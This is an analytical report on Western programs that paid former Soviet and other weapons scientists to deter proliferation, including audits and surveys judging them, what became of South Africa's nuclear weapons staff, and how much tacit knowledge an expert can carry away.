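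The pay and the center's right to inspect ended when the grant did. Many teams probably hoped for another grant, and some got one. A Japanese-funded project to detect signs of coming earthquakes in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, ran for six years and then continued as a new ISTC project. The State Department eventually began to "graduate" institutes that no longer needed its help, judging them partly by whether they paid salaries regularly and could attract other funding. It considered the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear institute in Moscow, to have graduated by fiscal year 2003.

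The ISTC also looked for other sources of money. From 1997, companies and government agencies could pay for research through the center and share the rights to the results. In 2005 these partners provided $21.5 million of the $51.3 million for new projects. The partners' share overstates commercial demand, since they included American government bodies such as the Department of Energy.

### Businesses instead of grants

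The Department of Energy's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention also paid scientists, but its long-term aim was to create private jobs. American national laboratories paired institutes in the former Soviet Union with American companies. Each company had to match the government's contribution in cash, staff time or equipment, and each proposal needed at least an outline of a business plan.

The program began with simpler projects between laboratories, because the department wanted to reach weapons scientists quickly. By October 2007 it had 447 of these and 479 projects that involved a company. Only three projects reached the final stage, in which a business was supposed to support itself. By then the department had spent about $309 million. It reported 2,790 new private jobs, but GAO could not confirm many of them.

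Its payments were also slow. The program had no agreement with Russia that exempted it from tax, so it paid participants through the ISTC, the STCU or an American foundation. As many as seven offices and organizations handled a payment, and scientists told GAO that they regularly waited three months to a year to be paid. A grant that paid every quarter would have been much better for a scientist who needed money soon to feed a family.

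The Nuclear Cities Initiative was more ambitious. Russia planned to shrink its nuclear weapons complex and estimated that its closed cities would need 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. Under a September 1998 agreement, the United States offered to help find investors, train residents in business and support new companies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reports that work began in three of the ten cities: Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. The initiative did not pay scientists directly. It worked in the cities' residential and business districts, outside the secret sites, in the hope that new employers there would let Russia shrink the restricted areas.

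By December 2000 the initiative had spent $15.9 million and employed about 370 people, mostly part time, or about $43,000 per job. That is more than nine times the yearly wages of a full-time senior scientist on an ISTC grant. The comparison is a little unfair, because the initiative was new and about half its projects, such as school exchanges and deliveries of medical equipment, were not meant to create jobs. But 70 percent of the money had been spent in the United States, mainly on the overheads and staff of American laboratories, and Russian officials complained about this.

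Two projects in Sarov show how much the results could differ. One was a computing center. Russia had bought 16 fast American computers in violation of US export controls, and it agreed to move them out of the weapons laboratory in return for Energy Department funding for the center. The center's part-time staff did contract research for Los Alamos while keeping their paid jobs at the weapons laboratory. The project was supposed to lead to commercial work, but at that stage it functioned much like a research grant.

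The other project was at Avangard, a factory that assembled and dismantled nuclear warheads. The project converted former weapons buildings into commercial space, where a Western company planned to make kidney dialysis supplies and hoped to employ about 150 of the factory's workers full time. If the project succeeded, those workers would leave weapons work and the factory would lose some of the space it needed to resume that work. This was redirection in the strict sense, but it depended on finding a company willing to invest in a closed Russian city.

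The Nuclear Cities Initiative ended in September 2006, when its agreement with Russia expired and the two governments did not renew it.

### Iraq, Libya and Russia's withdrawal

In 2004 the Energy Department extended its scientist program to Iraq and Libya at the State Department's request. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million in Iraq and approved 29 projects, including one to develop wheat that tolerates salty soil. Most of the projects were short because of the war, and few had commercial prospects.

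Libya needed a different approach because its government kept paying its former weapons scientists, about 200 of whom the Energy Department considered a proliferation risk. The department therefore concentrated on giving their workplaces a new purpose, and helped the nuclear research center at Tajura move into desalination. By May 2007 it had spent roughly $934,000 on Libya, but only about $24,000 of that in the country. The rest went to American laboratories.

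Russia had grown richer and no longer wanted help. President Dmitry Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would leave the ISTC. Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had negotiated the center's creation, told reporters that its mission was complete. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, Russian officials also disliked the ISTC's tax-free status and feared that the center exposed the country to espionage. They agreed in 2011 to let the approved projects finish and planned for Russia to leave by 2015.

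The center had supported about 76,000 scientists by then, most of them Russian, and they strongly favored keeping it but could not save it. Lisa Bergstrom, writing in WMD Junction, attributes this to their loss of political influence since Soviet times, as veterans of the security services gained power. The scientists may also have needed the grants less than before. In 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited said they were paying salaries regularly.

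The ISTC closed its Moscow headquarters and moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, to continue its work in other former Soviet states. The rest of Nunn-Lugar in Russia was also ending. The main agreement behind it expired in June 2013, and in late 2014 Russia stopped accepting American help to secure its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

The United States has since begun to withdraw from this work too. In July 2025 the State Department laid off nearly all the working-level staff of one office dealing with weapons of mass destruction, according to an anonymous former adviser in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The adviser, who did not name the office, had managed nonproliferation programs worth more than $50 million.

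On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations, including the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU). Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* reports that the center had by then put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects. It had also been trying to help Ukrainian scientists displaced by Russia's invasion. Four months before the order, American representatives had attended the board meeting that approved $16.2 million for 2025. The order removed one of the center's two main donors but did not close it, and the European Union remained a funder.

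The next day the State Department invited applications for $105 million in threat-reduction grants. Its announcement, *2026 CTR Non-Proliferation Programing* (2026), describes an office with new priorities. The office is meant to train foreign partners to keep American technology, including AI, biotechnology and advanced chips, from the Chinese Communist Party. It is also meant to help American companies sell small nuclear reactors abroad and help other countries enforce sanctions on Iran. The announcement does not mention civilian work for weapons scientists.

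## Did paying the scientists prevent proliferation?

The payments probably made some scientists less willing to work for hostile states, but nobody can show that they stopped a single sale. The absence of a sale doesn't show that a grant worked, because most Soviet weapons scientists would probably have sold nothing even without foreign money. To separate the effect of a grant from a scientist's own loyalty, the donors needed a control group of similar scientists who received no grant, but they never set one up.

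American officials had a good opportunity to test the grants in March 2001, when they had money for only 31 of the 92 ISTC proposals they considered suitable. If they had picked the 31 by lottery, the other 61 teams would have made a fair control group. Even then, an effect on actual sales of secrets would have been hard to detect. At about 35 people per project, the funded teams would have included about 1,100 scientists and the unfunded teams about 2,100. If one scientist in a thousand sold secrets and the grants had no effect, researchers would expect about one seller in the funded teams and two in the unfunded teams. Finding none in the funded teams could therefore easily be luck.

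Sales of weapons secrets would probably have been rare even without the payments, since most scientists stayed in their own countries even before the ISTC's first grants. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) wrote that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen.

Researchers have therefore studied more common outcomes, such as what scientists say they would do and whether they stay in science.

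### Ball and Gerber's survey

The best evidence in the programs' favor is a survey of more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. Deborah Ball, an analyst at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber conducted it in 2002 and 2003. The State Department paid for the survey to find out whether its own grants worked.

The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes a December 2004 lecture in which Ball presented the survey results. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. Overall, 21 percent said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields, including 12 percent of grant holders and 25 percent of everyone else. Ball concluded that "the programs work". *Russian Scientists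 and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) also judged the programs an overall success, but warned that policymakers still had to deal with the fifth of respondents who might go.

These figures do not quite fit together. If the two groups were equal in size, the overall figure should be

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 12\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 25\% = 18.5\%.$$

The average would be 21 percent if grant holders made up only about 31 percent of the sample. The Wilson Center's summary does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the main result.

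With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is also too wide to put down to chance. The harder problem is selection bias. Scientists had to seek grants and win them, so grant holders may have differed from other scientists before they received any money. A made-up example shows how this could produce the whole gap. Suppose that some scientists have good contacts in the West, and that 5 percent of these would consider a hostile state. Among scientists without such contacts, 32 percent would. Suppose also that grants change nobody's mind, but that three-quarters of grant holders have good contacts, compared with one-quarter of the others. Then the willing share in each group is

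$$\text{grant holders: } \tfrac{3}{4} \times 5\% + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 32\% \approx 12\%$$

$$\text{others: } \tfrac{1}{4} \times 5\% + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 32\% \approx 25\%.$$

These are the survey's figures, although the grants in the example have no effect at all.

The survey gives some reason to suspect such a bias. Older scientists and those in or near Moscow were less willing to go. American rules favored senior weapons scientists, who were presumably older, so part of the gap may reflect age.

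One of Ball's comparisons partly answers this objection. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Both groups had won funding, so talent and energy are less likely to explain the difference, though those with Western grants may still have had more friends abroad. Scientists who had applied for Western grants and failed would make another useful comparison, but there were only about 72 of them, so a percentage for that group could be wrong by ten points in either direction.

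Some respondents may also have answered dishonestly. A scientist who hopes for another American grant has a good reason to tell an American-funded survey that he would never work for Iran. Those who said yes agreed only to consider a job in their field, which might not have involved weapons.

The survey also missed many of the people the donors feared most. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so they could not question the staff of the nuclear weapons laboratories. Among the scientists they did reach, those with a background in weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the rest. Weapons scientists were still the right people to pay because of what they knew.

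The grants could have been good value even if their effect was fairly small. If the grants caused the whole gap, paying 100 scientists made 13 of them unwilling to go. At the ISTC's cost in the late 1990s, roughly $3,660 per participant a year, that is about $28,000 a year for each of the 13. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of 2,000 designers, that one in ten willing scientists meets a buyer and half of the buyers can use the knowledge. Keeping one expert from a buyer who can use the knowledge then costs about $560,000 a year. Even if selection bias accounts for three-quarters of the gap, the cost is about $2.3 million a year, which is little to pay to keep a bomb designer out of a hostile program. But the one-in-ten and one-half figures are invented, and real buyers may have been far rarer, which would make the cost much higher.

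### What the Soros grants show

Economists have better evidence on a different program. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation's first grants were $500 in cash, about a year's salary at the time. The working paper *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) counts more than 26,000 recipients of these grants.

Soros wanted to pay people within months, so the foundation skipped a long review and paid every applicant who met a few simple conditions. Applicants needed at least three publications in leading journals since 1988. They also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992, and had an income of no more than $1,000 that year.

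This rule created something close to an experiment, because a scientist with two publications is probably very similar to one with three, but only the one with three could get a grant. Ganguli compared scientists just below the cutoff with those just above it, and how the two groups changed over time. If nothing else separates the groups at the cutoff, any later difference is due to the grant. This largely avoids the selection problem in the Ball and Gerber survey.

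*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study, found that for scientists near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled publications, led significantly more people to stay in science, and had long-lasting effects. In the working paper, the grants kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where scientists had lower pay and fewer other jobs. These are large effects for a program whose 26,000 grants of $500 each cost $13 million, less than the Nuclear Cities Initiative spent in its first two years to employ about 370 people.

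But the study measured whether people stayed in science, not whether the grants prevented proliferation. The scientists Soros funded were basic researchers, mostly outside the weapons complex, and might have posed little risk wherever they went. Many weapons designers probably could not have shown three recent publications, because much of their work is secret. Leaving science is also usually harmless, though Danilenko's case was an exception, and a physicist who stays keeps his skills up to date.

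The working paper suggests that the $500 grants reduced emigration, but only from Moscow. The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of the highest-ranked scientists. These grants seem to have made emigration easier, probably because the scientists kept publishing and so remained attractive to foreign employers. A grant meant to keep a scientist in Russia can therefore help him get a job abroad. If that job is in Boston, his departure is a loss to Russian science but not proliferation.

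### What the auditors found

GAO auditors examined the narrower question of whether the money reached the right people. They reviewed the Energy Department's programs three times and were critical each time.

GAO's 1999 audit of the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention found that the Department of Energy program had spent $63.5 million by June 1998, and that 63 percent of it had stayed in the United States, mostly at the department's own laboratories. GAO could not determine how much of the rest reached scientists, because their institutes first deducted overheads, taxes and other fees. The critical article *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists* stressed that the department did not ask the institutes for receipts or payroll records. Some recipients were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction, and some projects might have accidentally given Russia militarily useful information.

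In response, the department limited the laboratories to 35 percent of each project's funding, dropped basic research, and began paying scientists directly and tax-free. It also began classifying participants by weapons experience, reviewing projects for military uses, and having Defense Department auditors check the payments. Congress then barred the program from paying anyone currently working on chemical or biological weapons or on missiles to deliver them. As GAO describes it, the ban did not mention current work on nuclear weapons.

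The 2001 audit found similar problems in the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which had also spent most of its money in the United States. Overhead made up 41 percent of what the American laboratories spent there. Russian officials told GAO that most of the scientists in the program were still doing weapons work and receiving a Russian salary for it.

Energy Department officials said the laboratories' expenses were start-up costs that would fall once companies invested, and that Russia's economic troubles had slowed the start. They defended the school exchanges and medical equipment as a way to attract investors, but none of the industry officials GAO interviewed said such improvements would make them more likely to invest. The department accepted GAO's recommendations. Congress had already told it to spend at least 51 percent of the initiative's 2001 funds in Russia.

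The 2007 audit examined the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention again and was the most damaging of the three. This time the department disputed much of it.

| GAO's finding in 2007 | The Energy Department's reply |
|---|---|
| In 97 projects, 54% of the 6,453 people paid claimed no weapons experience | Most participants in the whole program had such experience, and GAO had chosen its projects by judgment |
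| 15% of those paid were born in 1970 or later, and 10 of 22 institutes used the money to recruit and keep young staff | Projects needed some younger scientists to succeed |
| Many of the 2,790 reported jobs could not be confirmed, and 898 were part-time | Part-time jobs counted under the program's rules, and one institute had since supplied evidence for its figure |
| The program had no plan for ending, although Russia's economy had recovered | Reviews in 2004 and 2006 had confirmed the need for it, and the recovery was uneven |

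The department's first reply could be correct. It had reported 16,770 participants in all, and if just over half of those outside GAO's sample had weapons experience, so did most participants overall. But the department's own guidance required at least 60 percent of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

Some weapons scientists may have hidden their past. Defense Department auditors found that 90 percent of the people on one project had no weapons experience. Officials at the American laboratory in charge said the auditors were "just plain wrong", because the Russians were under orders not to discuss weapons work. GAO replied that the project's leader and other participants had been free to declare that work on their payment forms. In another case, an American official was confident that a $250,000 project supported former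 biological weapons scientists, but the Russian project leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work. The department cancelled the project.

The department's case for paying younger scientists is weaker. Officials at Livermore argued that age should not matter, because weapons expertise can pass from one generation to the next. But this is a poor reason to help weapons institutes hire young people, since it implies that their joining is itself a concern. Many of the institutes' officials were mainly afraid of losing staff to the United States and Western Europe, so American funding was partly discouraging scientists from taking jobs in the United States.

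This evidence does not prove that the program failed to prevent proliferation, since about $15 million of the $25.1 million paid out in the 97 projects went to people who claimed weapons experience. But the audits show that the other $10.1 million or so went to people who claimed none, whom the program was not intended for, and that the department had no good way of telling how much risk the rest of the money had reduced.

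### Did the money keep weapons institutes alive?

The objection that American grants freed Russian money for weapons is more serious, because it applies even when a grant reaches the right scientist. GAO warned in 1999 that the Nuclear Cities Initiative was likely to become "a subsidy program for Russia for many years". *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (Sokolski and Riisager, 2002) cited official reviews that raised the same concern about American aid to weapons institutes in general. Because monitoring was poor, some of the aid could have helped Russia maintain its weapons capabilities, and the measures of success were "egregiously vague".

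The National Research Council had judged the ISTC much more favorably in 1996. Its committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. Press reports had suggested that American money might be supporting Russian weapons research, but the committee found no evidence that ISTC funds had done so. It concluded that the center had met its primary objective of providing weapons scientists with civilian work. By then, about 12,500 scientists and engineers had received some salary support. Grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average, which the committee considered desirable. ISTC officials said they had meant to reduce the risk of proliferation by offering other work, not to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union.

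This verdict does not really answer the objection. An accountant can show that no grant paid for weapons research, but not what an institute would have done without the grants. The committee also judged the center by whether it supplied civilian work. It inferred that better-paid scientists were less likely to sell their knowledge, a plausible assumption that it did not test. Most of the people it met were beneficiaries or their managers, who had reason to praise the center.

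By the committee's figures, the size of the subsidy varied widely between institutes. At Arzamas-16, ISTC projects supported about 1,200 scientists for half their time, the equivalent of 600 full-time staff in a laboratory of 20,000. The Kurchatov Institute got less than 2 percent of its budget from the center. Grants this small could not have decided whether either institute survived. At some other institutes the committee visited, however, the center provided 10 to 50 percent of the budget. The objection has more force there, because an institute that loses half its income may well close.

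Keeping a Russian weapons institute open was not proliferation in itself, because Russia already had the weapons. In the mid-1990s, when institutes were missing payrolls for months, adding a few percent to their income was probably worth the risk of helping the Russian military a little. The money kept some experts fed and gave foreigners a reason to visit laboratories that had been closed to them.

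By 2007 this argument was much weaker. Salaries were mostly regular again, and one Ukrainian institute that GAO visited had just installed a marble foyer. A senior Russian atomic energy official told GAO that the Energy Department's program was no longer relevant. The department believed the danger of mass migration had passed, though it still worried that foreign states might recruit particular experts. One of its software projects ran more than six months late because key staff had left the Russian institute for better-paid jobs elsewhere.

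## What became of the people who built South Africa's nuclear weapons?

Most of the people who built South Africa's nuclear weapons found other work, though many earned less than before. The main survey found nobody who had gone on to help a foreign weapons program. Those who lost their jobs got only the arms industry's ordinary severance pay.

South Africa began work on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for use in mining, and finished its first bomb built to be dropped from an aircraft in 1982. By 1989 it had six devices and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk halted the program that year, ordered the devices destroyed on 26 February 1990, and told Parliament about them on 24 March 1993, according to NTI, a Washington organization that works on nuclear risks.

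*South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) puts the staff at about 1,000 over the program's life and 400 at its height. A narrower count, which excludes the people who enriched the uranium, puts the number directly involved at about 400 over the program's life and 230 when it stopped. Some of the later trouble came from the enrichment side of the program.

### A slow closure

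De Klerk's decision to dismantle the bombs did not put the staff out of work immediately, because they were needed to take them apart. He chose to dismantle one complete device at a time instead of first destroying half of every device, which would have disarmed the country faster. Wynand Mouton, the retired physicist who audited the work, thought the slower method would help the team get used to the decision.

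Armscor, the state arms company that ran the program, tried to turn its bomb plant, Advena, into a commercial business. The first large layoffs came in 1991. Denel, a new state company that took over most of Armscor's factories, closed the plant in 1993 and transferred or laid off the remaining staff.

The weapons builders were looking for jobs at a bad time. After the war in Angola ended, the government cut military spending sharply, and Armscor's workforce fell 42 percent, from 26,248 in 1989 to 15,210. The nuclear staff made up about 1 percent of the 1989 total. The Atomic Energy Corporation, the other obvious employer, had shrunk from 8,200 people to 2,900 by 1994, according to a telegram in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994).

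There is some evidence of resistance, but it dates from before de Klerk's presidency. After the government decided in 1985 to stop at seven devices, Armscor obtained money for a more advanced type of bomb and a new laboratory to develop it. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, argues that Armscor's leaders had a financial reason to want this, since many people would become redundant once the seven devices were finished. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, inspected the program for the IAEA in 1993, but he was inferring the leaders' motives. The advanced program never got far, and he describes no similar effort after 1989. Secrecy probably helped de Klerk, because the staff could hardly campaign in public for a program the government had never admitted to.

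### Who answered the survey

André Buys became manager of the bomb plant in 1981 and later a professor of engineering management. In March 2004 he sent a questionnaire to his former colleagues, and he reported the results in the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007). He had the names of 295 of an estimated 400 people. The questionnaire reached 258 people, and 125 (48.4 percent) replied. Seven of those had not worked on the program, which left 118 respondents.

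Because people had chosen whether to reply, Buys treated the 118 answers as if they were only 59 when he worked out the margin of error. For a result near 50 percent, this gives

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{59}} \approx 13 \text{ percentage points}.$$

That margin accounts for chance, but not for the people who are missing. About a hundred former staff were not on the list, and only one person on it had an address abroad. Anyone who had joined a foreign weapons program would have been hard to find and unlikely to reply. Buys checked that the sample matched the list in its share of men and women, but that is little evidence that it matched in other ways.

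Buys's past probably helped him get replies, since he knew the people and the plant, but it may also have made some answers less frank. The questionnaires were numbered and only he could match the numbers to names, so anyone admitting to an illegal offer would have been admitting it to a former boss.

### What happened to them

Thirty-eight percent of the respondents had been laid off, 31 percent had transferred to other jobs in the same state organizations, and 27 percent had resigned, some of them well before the program ended. About a quarter became unemployed when they left. Half of them found work within six months and 71 percent within a year, but 13 percent, or about four people, were still unemployed after four years.

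Income fell for 44 percent of respondents and rose for 22 percent. The outcome depended heavily on where they went next.

| Next step | People | Income rose | Unchanged | Income fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined another firm | 40 | 43% | 35% | 23% |
| Transferred within the state group | 38 | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| Unemployed, retired or self-employed | 38 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

Buys also asked how they felt about the program's end, and let them choose more than one answer. About 66 percent felt a sense of loss and found it hard to do "ordinary" work again, while 51 percent were glad the program had stopped, so at least 17 percent must have felt both. Only 14 percent thought South Africa should have kept its bombs. They answered more than ten years later, under a democratic government, and some may have been less glad in 1989.

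Four respondents, or 3.4 percent, said they had received foreign job offers related to nuclear work or armaments. At that rate, about 14 of the 400 would have received one. Buys did not investigate the offers, though he thought they were probably harmless. One man had not reported an approach at the time, and another respondent knew of someone who "had a contact in Syria". About 11 percent of respondents had worked abroad, and colleagues named six more people who had. Buys's figures are not comparable with those of Tikhonov and Ball, because they asked Russian scientists what they might do and he mostly asked what had already happened.

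### A risk model without a sale

Buys built a model of what could lead a former employee to pass on weapons knowledge. A foreign state must be able to find the person, and the person must know technical details of the weapons or their production and either agree to share them or be forced to. People might agree because they support that state's cause, are careless about secrecy, or want money. In the model, money tempts people more if they hold a grudge or have lost income. Loss of income is more likely if they were laid off with poor severance and could not find a good job.

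He then tested five of the links with his survey data:

| Proposed link | Buys's result |
|---|---|
| Qualifications and position in the program | Strong |
| How people left and what they did next | Strong |
| What they did next and their income | Strong |
| How people left and their satisfaction | Strong |
| Similarity of the new job to the old one and income | None found |

The satisfaction result is weaker than it looks. Buys calculated satisfaction by multiplying scores for seven things, including people's income, their months without work and whether they considered their severance package fair, rather than asking them how satisfied they were. A fall in income scored 0.5 and a sense of loss scored 0.8, so someone with only those two complaints scored 0.4, which counts as "very dissatisfied" on his index. By this measure, 71 percent of those laid off were very dissatisfied, but being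 laid off lowers several of the scores almost automatically. Only 8.5 percent of all respondents said they had left with a grudge.

Buys may also have dismissed the fifth link too quickly. Income fell for 57 percent of those whose new jobs made little or no use of their experience in the program, compared with 39 percent of those in directly related jobs and 29 percent of those in somewhat related ones. He published no test of these figures, but the test he used for the other links gives about a 2 percent probability of differences this large arising by chance. That test doesn't account for people choosing whether to take part in the survey.

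More importantly, none of the five links can show that lower income leads people to sell secrets, because Buys knew of no bomb builder who had sold any. The data do show that layoffs led to unemployment and lower income. Buys still rated the risk of secrets being sold as moderate to high, and called the absence of cases surprising. A lack of buyers may help explain it, since very few respondents had received any foreign offer. One told Buys, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested".

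### The threat to sell secrets

Staff laid off before April 1992 received one week's pay for each year of service. By the last layoffs, Denel was paying two weeks per year, up to six months' salary. For someone with the average service of seven and a half years, that meant about 7 weeks' pay under the earlier terms and 14 under the later ones, but half of those who became unemployed were out of work for six months or more. Nearly half of those laid off thought their packages were unfair. Many also believed, wrongly according to Buys, that the government had set aside money from the program's closure for them.

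A group from Advena took Denel to court over unfair labour practices. In March 1994, a month before South Africa's first democratic election, 16 former staff threatened to reveal what they knew "to the highest bidder" unless they received better packages. They wanted more than $1 million in total, or more than $62,500 each. Armscor obtained a court order forbidding them to disclose sensitive information and threatened to prosecute them under the secrecy laws. The former staff dropped their threat, and little more was heard of them.

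South African newspapers gave a more alarming account, which the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on. They reported that the 16 had offered to build bombs for anyone who would guarantee their salaries, and had threatened to name the foreign companies that had supplied the program. Naming the suppliers could have hurt the government even if no foreign buyer hired the 16. South Africa had refused to identify them to the IAEA's inspectors, partly because doing so could have led to prosecutions for breaking international sanctions.

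Some of the 16 later told Buys in private that the threat had been a bluff to improve their bargaining position. They had an obvious reason to say this, but their behavior supports the claim, because someone who seriously meant to sell bomb designs would be unlikely to tell the newspapers first. Danilenko, by contrast, had quietly contacted the Iranian embassy. The 16 were dangerous mainly because a foreign government might have read about them and made a real offer.

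Buys concluded that the state should have offered staff special packages and contracts in which they promised never to work on nuclear weapons for anyone. If 38 percent of the 400 lost their jobs, paying each $62,500 would have cost about $9.5 million, less than the Nuclear Cities Initiative spent in its first two years. Clearer instructions about secrecy would have cost almost nothing, but a third of respondents did not report being briefed on the continuing need for it, and those who were briefed remembered different rules.

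### The suppliers who were charged

The best-documented case of South African help to a foreign nuclear program involved contractors. In 2004 the authorities arrested two long-term residents of South Africa, Gerhard Wisser, who was German, and Daniel Geiges, who was Swiss. Prosecutors charged them with trying to obtain equipment for Libya's gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Both eventually pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences. They had long been associated with an engineering company. A state witness said the company had imported equipment for South Africa's own nuclear program in the 1980s.

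Their associate Johan Meyer worked for the state uranium enrichment company until 1980, when he resigned to start a business that supplied piping to the company's plants. All three were linked to the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran. None of them belonged to the group Buys surveyed. Meyer had left the company nine years before the program stopped, so a better severance package in 1993 would not have affected him.

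Kelley believes the problem went further. He writes that many South Africans joined the Khan network, and that it used former staff of the nuclear research center at Pelindaba to build uranium-processing equipment for Libya. The bomb plant had also made powerful magnets of a type used in centrifuges. According to Kelley, people and equipment from that work "were marketed to" the network. If any of those people accepted an offer, Buys was wrong to think that no bomb builder had become involved. But Kelley names none of them, and elsewhere says only that the magnet work "may have" helped Khan. His claims about enrichment are more convincing because the Meyer case supports them.

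*South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione, 2004) mentions reports of South African scientists working in Middle Eastern countries, but gives no names and does not describe their work there.

The person who worried foreign governments most was not from the nuclear program. He was Wouter Basson, an army doctor who had run the apartheid military's secret chemical and biological weapons work. After leaving the army in the early 1990s, he made several trips to Libya, and American and British officials pressed South Africa to do something about him. In 1995 Nelson Mandela's government rehired him into the military medical service, where it could watch him more closely. There is no public proof that he gave Libya any weapons knowledge. Rehiring one man cost little money, but a government could not safely make it a general policy, because other experts would learn that visiting Libya might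 get them rehired too.

### Why so little happened

The program's small size explains a good deal. Only about half of the 230 people employed at the end, or 115, worked directly on the weapons. Using the same invented fractions as in the earlier example of 2,000 Soviet designers, the expected number of successful sales would be

$$115 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.6.$$

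Even if the South Africans had been as willing to sell as the imagined Soviet designers, there would most likely have been one sale or none. Their apparent good behavior is therefore weak evidence that weapons scientists in general can be trusted.

Most of them also had skills they could use elsewhere. The bomb plant employed many mechanical and electrical engineers, and only 26 percent of respondents said they had specialized knowledge that the program's end had made obsolete. This minority had the most to offer a foreign weapons program and probably the most trouble finding equivalent work. The others could find ordinary jobs more easily, and strict internal secrecy had limited how much of the design each of them knew.

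The slow closure spread the layoffs over about two years, which gave people time to look for other work. State employers took in almost a third of the respondents, though those employers were cutting staff overall. In August 1993, South Africa also made it a crime for its citizens to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The 16 who issued their threat seven months later therefore risked prison if they carried it out. The Russian engineers who went to North Korea had faced no such law, according to Kunadze.

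## How much of a weapons program can an expert carry away?

One expert can carry away only a small part of a weapons program. The rest stays behind with colleagues, workshops, suppliers and records. But that small part may save years of work for a buyer who already has nearly everything else.

Much of what stays behind is tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea in the mid-20th century, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they stay upright, and nobody learns to ride from a manual. Polanyi also feared state control of science and argued that only people who had done research could manage it (Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, 2013).

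In a 1995 paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common view that nobody can "uninvent" the bomb. They argued that published physics will survive almost anything, but skills decay without practice and disappear if nobody teaches them to a new generation. After perhaps two generations without designing or building warheads, a country might have to reinvent them, even if it still had the old drawings. If a weapon's makers can lose the skill while keeping the documents, a foreign buyer will also need more than the documents.

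### What designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but did not trust them alone. One said the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the size of the test explosion came within 25 percent of it.

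Knowing when to trust the computer took experience. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". In the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 to 70 good designers, depending on the count. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency responsible for American warheads, said in 2005 that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus" (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Slate).

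Manufacturing needed judgment too. Factories often nicked or scratched parts, and no rule could determine which flaws mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, assessed 150 to 200 reports of such damage a month for each weapon system.

Nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined warheads, so their accounts may not apply as well to cruder weapons, which leave more room for error and probably require less judgment. Their views on nuclear testing are a weaker reason for caution. Many opposed a test ban and argued that judgment depends on tests, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgment. But the few who favored a ban also said that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their software.

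### Programs that repeated the work

Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, needed far more people than its founders expected. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

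If documents could replace that work, later programs should have been much faster. The dates in the table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Program | Start to first atomic test | Help with the bomb's design |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None from an earlier program |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description of an American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
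| France | 1955–1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Little |

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet effort to copy the American bomb, later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the number of experiments his team had to do. When he requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, and he ended up needing many times that number.

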